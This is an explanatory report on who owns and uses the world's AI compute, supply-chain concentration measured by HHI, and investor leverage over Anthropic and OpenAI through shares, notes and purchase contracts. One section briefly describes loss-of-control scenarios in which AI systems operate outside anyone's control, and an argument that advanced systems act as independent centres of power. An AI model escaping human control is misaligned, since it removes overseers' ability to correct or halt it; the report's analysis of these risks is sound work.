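# Concentrated control over AI compute and platforms, and how to analyse it alongside technical capability

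## What is control over AI, and how does it differ from what AI can do?

Control over artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability to decide who may use an AI system or its inputs, for what, and on what terms. Capability is what the system can do given a task, tools and a budget. The two vary independently. For example, one company may fully control a program that does little more than sort email, while several parties share control over one that can break into computer networks.

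A few companies hold part of this control. Advanced AI runs on specialised chips, and the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. How much this matters depends on what ownership allows those companies to do and on what the AI systems running on their chips can do.

### From chips to users

A person who types a question into a chatbot relies on a long series of suppliers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, treats the series as a set of production steps, each with its own inputs. An AI service needs a trained model and computing power to run it. Training the model also takes computing power, along with data and algorithms. Computing power comes from chips, which require logic circuits, memory, packaging (the step that joins the two) and lithography machines to print the circuits. All of this runs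 on electricity, and both the chips and the power supply depend on refined minerals. Economists call a supplier "upstream" of the firms that buy from it, and those firms "downstream".

Nvidia and AMD design AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch firm ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines. Data-centre operators then install the chips by the thousand, connect them and keep them powered. The largest operators, called hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. All except Meta run a cloud business, renting computing to others over the internet.

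Developers use this computing power to make models. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are learned from data. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose models. Most users reach a model through a system built around it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Some developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the weights so that others can run the model on their own hardware.

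Developers often reach users through a platform, a service that others must go through to build, sell or use AI. Examples include a cloud company's marketplace of models and the default assistant on a phone.

*Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) notes that people use "compute" to mean the number of calculations a task needs, the chips, or the whole assembly of hardware and software. Here it means the computing power used to develop, train and run AI systems, and by extension the chips that supply it. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is rated at about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These figures use rated speeds, and a company may get less useful work from its chips.

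Compute has two main uses, training and inference. Training builds a model. Its first phase, which uses the most compute, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Bengio and colleagues, and further rounds refine the result. Inference runs the finished model to do work such as answering questions. A single answer costs very little, but Vipra and Myers West note that hundreds of millions of them can cost more than the training did. A party that can refuse chips for training can prevent a new model from being built, while one that can refuse chips for inference can stop a model that people already rely on.

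The term "AI supply chain" is a simplification. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of about 9,700 organisations, with links drawn from more than 13,000 public documents dated November 2022 to October 2026. One firm often has several roles; a cloud provider may also train models and sell applications. The network also contains loops, as when company A invests in B, B in C, and C in A. The map is densest around the 36 model providers from which the search began, and it leaves out private deals, which probably contain some of the most important terms.

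Cen and colleagues write that "Dependencies create power," but Akimitsu adds that control of an input amounts to control of the output only if nobody else can supply the input. A chokepoint is a stage with so few suppliers that one of them can stop everything after it. The usual measure of concentration at a stage is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares. Four equal firms give 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000. United States competition authorities regard anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. In July 2026 Akimitsu put the HHI at about 1,150 for the use of frontier models, based on data from a single service that routes requests to models, and at 10,000 for the most advanced lithography, where ASML is the only maker. Power depends on whether buyers can go elsewhere, so a high index does not prove it. A large firm may have won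 its share by being better and may lose it again.

### Four kinds of control

European Union merger law has to define control because it applies when one company gains control of another. The provisions in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2002)711* define control as rights, contracts or any other means that confer "the possibility of exercising decisive influence" on a company, for instance through ownership of its assets or the right to use them. In an older notice, available on the legal database Lexploria, the European Commission stressed that a party able to exert such influence has control even if it never does so. The Commission also accepted that, in exceptional cases, a supplier could gain control through very important long-term supply agreements or credit, if these came with structural links between the companies.

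In AI too, control is a power that somebody holds whether or not they use it, and ownership is only one way of getting it. It helps to distinguish between owning an input, having the right to use it, being able to withdraw it, and setting the rules for its use.

Ownership is a bundle of rights to use a thing, decide who else uses it, take income from it and sell it. An owner can transfer some of these rights to others for years and keep the rest. Epoch AI counts rented chips as owned by the cloud company, regardless of whose models run on them. This is a simplification, because some data centres have joint owners and others serve as collateral for loans.

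The right to use an input often belongs to someone other than its owner. OpenAI and Anthropic do nearly all their work on chips that cloud companies own. Google owns chips and has a frontier laboratory, Google DeepMind, but the laboratory gets only some of the chips. Google needs others for search and advertising, and rents some to outside customers, including Anthropic, which competes directly with DeepMind. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore treats how much compute exists, who owns it and who uses it as three separate questions.

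Rights to use chips also differ in how much control they give. Cloud companies sell access to developers' models, which they run on chips in their own data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) warns that a developer may earn money from these chips and still lack "operational control" over them. For example, the developer cannot move them to research.

People can also use something without having any right to it. *Access revisited* summarises the theory of the social scientists Ribot and Peluso, who define access as "the ability to benefit from things", which is broader than having a right to them. For example, whoever runs chips smuggled into China in breach of American export controls benefits from them without having a legal claim to them.

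Withdrawal is the power to take an input away or refuse the next delivery. It works far better for some inputs than for others. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that a supplier can keep chips from a would-be user because chips are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to restrict. A developer can cut a customer off from a model that runs on the developer's own servers, and an available model can be shut down, as two Anthropic models were in June 2026. But a developer cannot recall an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it.

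Akimitsu's arithmetic shows why withdrawing an input can be a graver threat than raising its price. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises that cost by about θ%. For example, if gallium, a metal used in some chips, made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price would add about 0.1% to the cost of the chip, which hardly anyone would notice. Without any gallium, the chip could not be made. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, and in 2024 it banned exports of the metal to the United States.

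An organisation can set rules for AI without owning or using it. A developer's terms of service may forbid certain tasks, and a government may forbid a sale between two foreign companies. But rules depend on somebody being able to detect a breach and respond, which in practice often means withdrawing access. A country that buys its own data centre to set its own rules for AI may therefore find that a foreign supplier can still cut off the software or spare parts. Stanford HAI, an institute at Stanford University, assesses the "AI sovereignty" products now on sale to governments by whether they increase operational control and whether they reduce dependence on the supplier, and a product could do either without the other.

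### An invented example

Two hypothetical cloud companies, Alder and Birch, rent out chips under identically worded contracts. The cloud company owns the chips, the tenant uses them, and the cloud company may end the arrangement at 30 days' notice. Alder's tenant has a system that sorts customer email, while Birch's tenant, a developer called Cedar, has one that can break into a company's network. Alder and Birch have the same kind of control over very different systems, and nobody could tell from the contracts which system is dangerous.

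Now take Cedar's system alone. Four parties have some control over it, each of a different sort.

| Party | Owns | May use the system | Can withdraw | Sets rules for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | the chips | no | the chips, at 30 days' notice | its tenants |
| Cedar | the model | yes | access, from any customer | its customers |
| A bank, Cedar's customer | neither | yes, to test its own defences | nothing | its own staff |
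| The government | neither | no | chips or access, by a lawful order | everyone above |

Suppose Cedar retrains the model, and its success rate rises from 10 to 80 out of 100 test networks. The table does not change. If Birch then buys Cedar, the first two rows merge, but the success rate stays at 80. If Cedar then publishes the weights, the rate is still 80, but nobody can withdraw the copies that strangers have downloaded, and the table gains a row for each of those strangers.

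### Where the distinction gets harder

Capability is less fixed than a test score suggests. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Many systems now do better on hard problems when they have more compute to work through intermediate steps before answering, and software tools also extend what a model can do. So if Birch halved Cedar's supply of chips, the system might break into fewer networks, even though its weights had not changed. Whoever allocates compute therefore partly decides how capable a system is, and for which users. Control and capability remain distinct concepts, but a change in one can cause a change in the other.

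Technical work on AI safety often uses "control" in a second sense. Bengio and colleagues use the word for the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by halting it. This sense concerns whether the system does what its operators want, regardless of who they are, so a system that obeys a tyrant counts as controlled. Clear ownership doesn't guarantee this kind of control, because the system can still malfunction. In what Bengio and colleagues call a loss of control scenario, one or more systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and a table of owners and contracts would not help.

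Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) think the idea of a human controller is already out of date for part of AI. In *The Digital Gorilla*, they argue that certain advanced systems have become centres of power in their own right, a fourth kind of actor beside people, states and enterprises. Their claim is about function, and they do not attribute personhood to the systems. Their examples include software that screens job applicants and decides on loans with very little human involvement.

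The examples don't seem to fully support the conclusion. A bank that leaves its loan decisions to a system can usually still switch it off or change the supplier, and under the European definition, an unused power still counts as control. But this objection holds only while switching the system off remains a real option. If the bank has dismissed everyone who knew how to assess a loan, its control is mostly formal. Bengio and colleagues include this kind of over-reliance among the ways people could lose control of AI.

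### One question or two?

A judgement about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of very large harm that society could not easily reverse, usually needs facts about both capability and control. Capability limits how much harm a system could do. Control affects who could order the harm, who could prevent it, and how many users would suffer from one bad decision. Cedar's system is more worrying at a success rate of 80 than at 10, and at 80 it also matters whether one careful firm runs it or anybody can. But if a system cannot do a particular kind of damage, who owns it does not add to the risk of that damage.

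Even if a minister needs to know about both control and capability, a single analysis need not cover both, because the minister can read separate reports by two teams. Separate teams can each use methods they know, but they may miss links between the two subjects, such as the one between Cedar's chip supply and its success rate. A joint team might notice that link but do both halves of the work less well.

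The work currently comes mostly from two research traditions. Political economists study how ownership, markets and political power shape one another. In this tradition, Vipra and Myers West, writing for the AI Now Institute, look at how compute affects who can build AI, what kind they build and who profits. Capability evaluators run structured tests of what AI systems can do and often compare the results with danger thresholds. Bengio and colleagues bring together the evaluators' findings.

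## Who owns the world's AI compute, and who uses it?

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. The estimates cover all the leading AI chips that companies have acquired since 2022, weighted by speed. Those chips totalled about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

Google owns the most AI compute. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Most of these are TPUs, chips that Google designs itself, and it owns fewer Nvidia chips than Meta does. Meta has about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, or 11.5%, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together hold another 34.5%.

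The owners outside this group are much smaller. CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips), had about 850,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI, the developer formerly called xAI and now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world total. The remaining share, roughly a sixth of the total, belongs to dozens of smaller neoclouds, "sovereign AI" projects championed by governments outside the United States, and firms such as Tesla. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of this share.

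### How the ownership estimates work

Companies rarely publish how many AI chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from sales. For Nvidia, whose chips make up most of the total, it calculates the number sold from revenue and average prices. Dividing those chips among buyers is harder. Nvidia regularly tells investors that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how much each one buys. Microsoft, the biggest, accounts for about 21%.

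Epoch AI then checks these shares against the buyers' spending. Analysts put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had held in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending, which seems unlikely because Meta was racing to build AI data centres. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%. It also adjusts for discounts. If the hyperscalers make up a fraction h of the market and pay a fraction d less per chip than everyone else, they get (1 − hd)/(1 − d) times as many chips as their share of revenue suggests. With h at one half and a discount of 5% to 10%, they get 1.03 to 1.06 times as many.

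Ownership is easier to assign for chips that cloud companies design themselves. Through 2025, Google owned all TPUs and Amazon owned all Trainium chips, including those rented to customers.

Some of the data is sparse. One research firm's estimate for 2024 is almost the only evidence on Oracle's purchases before 2025. Epoch AI extended the same firm's 2024 figures for buyers of AMD chips into 2025, with a wide range of 30% to 60% for Meta's share. The count omits the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, though these are few. It also treats a chip as owned once the seller books the revenue, which can be months before anyone switches the chip on.

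The unit used to measure compute also matters. Epoch AI warns that H100-equivalents work best for measuring training capacity, because inference often depends more on memory than on raw speed. Measured by a newer index that accounts for memory and the links between chips, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its rated compute grew only 2.6-fold.

The 71% figure may be slightly low. A day after publishing it in April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error that had added about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, to the world total without assigning them to any named owner. If the 71% is still based on the old total, the corrected share is nearly 75%.

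Epoch AI left the first quarter of 2026 out of this comparison because the data were not final. Later sales figures suggest that holdings have since changed considerably. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, Google's partner in making TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than half of Google's TPU stock at the end of 2025. Some of the 2026 output will belong to Anthropic, which has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs directly from Broadcom. In spring 2026, Epoch AI expected Anthropic to receive 10% to 20% of the year's production.

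### Who uses the chips

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of compute use by five American developers. Epoch AI explains in *AI Chip Users* (2026) that it started with these because it knows the American industry better; it does not yet cover the leading Chinese developers. The table compares what each company owned at the end of 2025 with what its AI developers used, in millions of H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets where Epoch AI gives them.

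| Company | Owned | Used for its own AI development and services |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | almost none | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
| Google | 4.98 (4.25–5.85) | 1.58 (1.01–2.55), by Google DeepMind |
| Anthropic | almost none | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |
| Meta | 2.31 (1.87–2.84) | 1.00 (0.61–1.64), by Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| SpaceXAI | about 0.55 | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) |

OpenAI's figure is one of the better supported. The company disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips, using the mix Nvidia was selling at the time and the power each chip draws in a server. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gave a similar result, 1.64 million H100-equivalents.

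The main source for Anthropic's computing capacity is a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI may have reasons to distort a competitor's figure, and this one looks high relative to spending. It is 74% of OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain part of the gap. The true figure is still unlikely to be very low, because one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, already held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic rented many more chips elsewhere.

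Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used 1.58 million H100-equivalents. Google owned 4.98 million, about 69% of them were running, and DeepMind used about 46% of those (4.98 × 0.69 × 0.46 = 1.58). The 46% is the least certain of these figures. Alphabet, Google's parent, has said that about half of its machine-learning compute served Google Cloud, which both rents chips to outsiders and runs DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's work took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which averages to 46%, but it considers anything from 32% to 67% plausible. Meta discloses even less about how it divides its chips between its frontier laboratory and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its users, and Epoch AI calls its own estimate of that split "vibe-sy".

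The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic also differ slightly in what they cover. Anthropic's includes the chips that cloud companies use to run its models for their own customers, while OpenAI's probably excludes the equivalent chips at Microsoft. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by as much as a quarter.

Even with these errors, the columns for owning and using clearly differ. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the largest user of compute owned almost none, and the largest owner's laboratory used less than a third of its parent's compute. Most of the difference comes from renting and from Google's and Meta's other uses for their chips. Hyperscalers also rent compute themselves. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives the example of Microsoft, which obtains some compute from neoclouds and rents it on to its own customers.

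Several companies can have different roles at a single site. At Stargate Abilene, a large data centre in Texas, the developers Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site, Oracle reportedly buys all the chips, and OpenAI uses them. These arrangements can also change quickly. SpaceXAI built Colossus 1, a data centre in Tennessee, for its own models, but in 2026 it agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic. Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI as the owner and Anthropic as the user. The contracts determine what a tenant can demand and what an owner can take back.

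### If two developers keep growing faster than the world

The median estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were operating worldwide at the end of 2025 if chips take three months to install, which would put the five developers' share at 38%. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were operating and their share rises to about half, although the estimates for Google and Meta would also fall somewhat. The rest of the world's AI compute served recommendation systems, smaller developers, and image and video models, among other things.

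OpenAI and Anthropic have a growing share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Anthropic's grew nearly sixfold in 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled.

In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, the two companies together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share therefore grows by a factor of 4/3 each year, reaching 20 × (4/3)^t per cent after t years. It doubles every ln 2 / ln(4/3) years, or about 2.4 years, so it reaches 40% after about 2.4 years and 80% after about 4.8. It would reach 100% after about 5.6 years, so before then either the two companies' compute must grow more slowly or the world total must grow faster.

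The result depends heavily on the growth rates. If the world's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the latest year Epoch AI measured, and the two developers still quadruple theirs each year, their share doubles in 1.6 years. If they only triple theirs, their share takes 4.8 years to double. If they started with a 15% share, the lower end of Epoch AI's range for the pair, they would reach 40% about a year later.

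Spending also limits this growth. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, they can keep quadrupling their compute only if the world's stock quadruples too. That would require annual spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. It doesn't treat its illustration as a forecast, so citing the 80% as one would be a mistake. The firmer conclusion is that a gap this large in growth rates, if it lasts, turns a minority share into a majority within a few years.

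### Counting by company and by country

Measured by company, ownership today has an HHI of at least 1,154, the same as a market of about nine equal-sized firms (10,000 divided by 1,154 is 8.7). Google's 25% contributes 25² = 625, and Meta's 11.5% contributes 132. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle hold 34.5% between them, which adds 397 if they divide it equally. The total is a minimum because an unequal division would give a higher sum of squares and every other owner adds something.

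The true figure cannot be much higher. If Google is the largest owner, the most uneven split possible among those three companies would give one as much as Google, another the remaining 9.5%, and the third nothing. Even with that split, and with the 29% outside the five held by companies with 5.5% each, which is more than CoreWeave has, the index would be only about 1,630. The threshold for a highly concentrated market is 1,800.

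The index is much higher when calculated by country. The five hyperscalers are all American, and their combined 71% share alone contributes 71² = 5,041. Including CoreWeave and SpaceXAI, also American, raises the US share to about 78% and the index to about 6,100.

Both counts are correct, but they are useful for different questions. The number of companies matters to a developer who wants to rent chips and can get competing offers from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. It matters much less if a single government can give all of them the same order, because the developer would then have few other places to rent from.

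American cloud companies build data centres abroad, so a company's nationality does not determine where its chips are. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, using customs records, that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier study of large AI installations, found that 75% of their combined performance was in the United States and 15% in China. The study cautioned that location does not determine who uses the machines, because customers can access many of them remotely.

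### The gap between the United States and China

The figure of just over 5% for Chinese companies leaves out smuggled chips. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI found evidence of nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in indictments and investigative reporting. Because much smuggling goes undetected, it estimated the true total through 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China and would bring the country's share of the world's stock to roughly a tenth.

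Trade statistics also point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* presents this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Chinese companies can also rent American chips in data centres outside China, which was still legal in early 2026. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is an Oracle customer. Epoch AI counts such chips as belonging to the cloud company, so its ownership figures probably overstate the gap in use.

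The gap is visible at individual sites in China. Huawei, the country's leading maker of AI chips, runs one of its largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the site had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate draws on satellite images, in which finished buildings and the blurred blades of moving cooling fans show which halls are running. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents and its computing equipment can draw 170 megawatts. China has plenty of electricity, but Horinger's figures work out at about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, little more than half the roughly 860 at Stargate Abilene.

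Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a Chinese site larger than Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia. It has an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents, which ByteDance may own and use. That is about a tenth of Colossus 2's compute.

China could not close the gap by building more data centres unless it had more chips to put in them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. In that case, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia would have about 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and would get about 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte, giving it about 99 times as much compute in total. A forecast two years out is uncertain, and this one assumes that Chinese memory production grows roughly as planned, but the gap is so large that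 even a substantial error would leave Huawei far behind.

The chip shortage already affects Chinese developers. DeepSeek, a laboratory known for its open-weight models, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips in Inner Mongolia, but TechNode (2026) reports that the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make. DeepSeek intends to use the chips for inference and has no current plans to train models on them.

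Chinese organisations have less compute than American ones but have not released fewer models. In a sample of 164 frontier models released in 2025, Akimitsu counts 79 from Chinese organisations and 68 from American ones. Release counts don't measure how good the models are or how many people they can serve, and the number they can serve depends directly on chips.

### Further up the supply chain

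The owners of compute depend in turn on a few suppliers. Akimitsu calculated the HHI for each stage of the supply chain as of July 2026. The last column of the table converts each HHI into the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same value.

| Stage | Largest suppliers | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | largest firm, 19% | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | largest three, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
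| Chip-design software | largest three, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | largest firm, 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Most advanced lithography | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1 |

Concentration rises steadily from the services people use to the machines that make the chips. Ownership of AI compute, at about 1,150, belongs near the top of this table with the least concentrated stages. Google, Amazon and Microsoft compete for the same cloud customers, but their chips need memory from the same three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron), and TSMC does almost all advanced packaging. Google depends less on Nvidia because it designs its own chips, but its TPUs still need that memory and packaging. An accident at one of these suppliers, or a government order to it, could therefore delay all the hyperscalers at once, however evenly they divide the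 finished chips.

Akimitsu grades these numbers by quality. The cloud figure is a proxy, because it measures revenue from all cloud services and not AI capacity. The figures for memory and packaging come from market-research firms. Where a source groups small suppliers together, Akimitsu leaves them out of the sum of squares, so the index is an underestimate.

### Does a high index mean power?

Akimitsu sets out economists' reasons for not inferring market power from concentration. One is that a firm may have won its share by being better. Another, which Carl Shapiro argued in 2019, is that a national or industry-wide share may not correspond to any market in which buyers choose. In the same year, Steven Berry and colleagues insisted on studying each industry separately. The choice of market boundary can even reverse a trend. One study found that between 1990 and 2014, concentration in American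 product markets rose nationally but fell locally.

Epoch AI's estimates of use are just as sensitive to where the market boundary is drawn. The five developers' holdings contribute only about 325 to an HHI when measured as shares of all AI compute in operation. If those five were the whole market, the same chips would give an HHI of about 2,220, which counts as "highly concentrated". Estimates of chip makers' shares also depend on what is counted. Akimitsu reports that one firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the main processors in AI data centres. By Epoch AI's count, however, Nvidia had sold a little over 13 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or about 65%. The figures probably differ because many market estimates cover only chips for sale, whereas Epoch AI includes the TPUs that Google kept for itself and its tenants. The leading firm alone would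 contribute about 7,400 to an HHI with an 86% share, but about 4,200 with a 65% share.

Akimitsu replies that the supply-chain figures avoid this difficulty because each stage is a single step that nobody can work around. This is convincing for lithography, which has only one seller however the market is defined. The reply is weaker for the least concentrated stages, models and clouds. Customers can often switch models, and some can switch clouds, so those two indices depend on how the market is defined, much as Shapiro warned.

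The reply also leaves open how much power the buyers have. Akimitsu concedes that a high market share may give a seller little power over prices when its customers are powerful, and Nvidia's are. About half of its data-centre revenue comes from five companies, which pay less per chip than smaller buyers. Two of them, Google and Amazon, also make their own chips. Nvidia has responded by investing in neoclouds, which Epoch AI interprets as partly an attempt to stop a few large buyers from dominating its market.

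## How do investment and long contracts give one company control over another?

Nvidia, as a supplier, uses its stakes in neoclouds to shape the market it sells into. The terms of most such deals are private. Anthropic's became partly public in October 2026, when it had to file a prospectus with the American securities regulator in order to sell shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange. Anthropic rents much of its compute from its own shareholders, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and later amendments describe these ties in unusual detail. But Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Anthropic had blacked out some terms, including chip prices and the revenue targets attached to Google's funding.

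### Shares and votes

A share normally gives its owner a claim on profits and a vote. Anthropic's suppliers, however, hold Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as the Class A shares sold to the public but carry no vote. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports, citing the amendment of 17 November, that Amazon will own 14.7% of the company after the share sale and Google 13.7%.

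Anthropic's founders and a trust hold voting control of the company, rather than its outside investors. The seven founders jointly hold a single Class F share, which has no claim on profits but always carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects and removes a majority of the board. In board elections, the founders' share counts only for the remaining seats, although the blog thezvi reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

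Amazon and Google therefore cannot vote out the directors if they dislike the company's direction, as large shareholders usually would. Amazon doesn't even have an observer on the board. Either company can still sell its shares, and Class N shares generally regain their votes when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, but a buyer of both stakes could not outvote the founders.

OpenAI has a similar split. After its restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the business, while a non-profit foundation appointed the board.

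### Convertible notes and staged funding

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares, often at a price fixed in advance. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, Amazon holds about $6.2 billion of notes that could convert into 1.84 billion shares. That works out at $3.37 a share. Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83, and at that price Amazon's would be worth about $153 billion. If Anthropic failed before Amazon converted the notes, Amazon would be a creditor and get paid before shareholders.

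Full conversion would raise Amazon's stake to 23.8%. A cap prevents this, but Amazon can waive the cap and has chosen not to. Waiving it would give Amazon a larger share of the profits but still no votes. The October filing set the cap at 12%, below the 14.7% that Amazon owns, so the two percentages presumably use different bases.

Money that an investor has promised but not yet paid gives more day-to-day leverage. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more. According to Mint's *Explained*, it arrives in instalments of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Google tied its remaining $20 billion to performance targets, then used $10 billion of it to buy shares alongside the public sale. This leverage ends with the last instalment, and it weakens once the developer can raise money elsewhere. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from the public sale alone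 (Anthropic, 2026).

Broadcom leases TPUs to Anthropic and provides credit by agreeing to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period, and the interest is added to the debt each quarter. After five years, an unpaid $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion at the normal rate and about $1.90 billion at the higher one, so Broadcom gains leverage over Anthropic as Anthropic's position gets worse.

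### Minimum purchases

Anthropic's largest commitments are to buy things. The table combines its minimum cloud purchases with other contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) took the minimums from the 2 November amendment, and the other contracts are listed in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| Supplier | Amount | Kind of figure | How Anthropic can leave |
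|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | minimum | if Google commits a serious breach |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | minimum | if Amazon commits a serious breach |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion, to June 2033 | minimum | after a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion, five-year leases | rent before interest | only on default |
| SpaceXAI | $120.5 billion, into 2029 | maximum | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
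| Google and other TPU providers | $125–150 billion, delivered 2028–2031 | estimate | not disclosed |

Anthropic's payment commitments totalled $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion eight days later, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. About $70 billion falls due within a year. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* notes that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may pay but has not firmly committed to. Press totals that combine minimums, maximums and estimates, such as the $807 billion that circulated in October, measure neither what Anthropic must pay nor what it expects to pay.

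The Google and Amazon contracts contain a "true-up", which requires Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. If Anthropic's needs fell and it moved $20 billion of work from Amazon to a cheaper rival, leaving its Amazon spending $20 billion below the minimum, it would pay the rival and still owe Amazon the $20 billion. Up to the minimum, using Amazon's chips would add nothing to what Anthropic already owed, so a rival could hardly undercut Amazon on price.

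This leverage exists only when the developer wants less compute than it promised to buy. Anthropic currently wants more than it can get, so the minimums mostly help it by reserving capacity that other companies would also like. They would become a burden if its own customers left, and many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June 2026 Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract.

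### Exclusivity

Investors used to ask for exclusivity more openly. When Amazon first invested in Anthropic in 2023, it got preferred access to Anthropic's technology and a promise that Anthropic would run its AI mainly on Amazon's cloud, as Salzburger Nachrichten's *Amazon pumpt Milliarden in KI-Entwickler Anthropic* reported. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025. It then kept a right of first refusal, which let it match any rival's offer of new capacity. It gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

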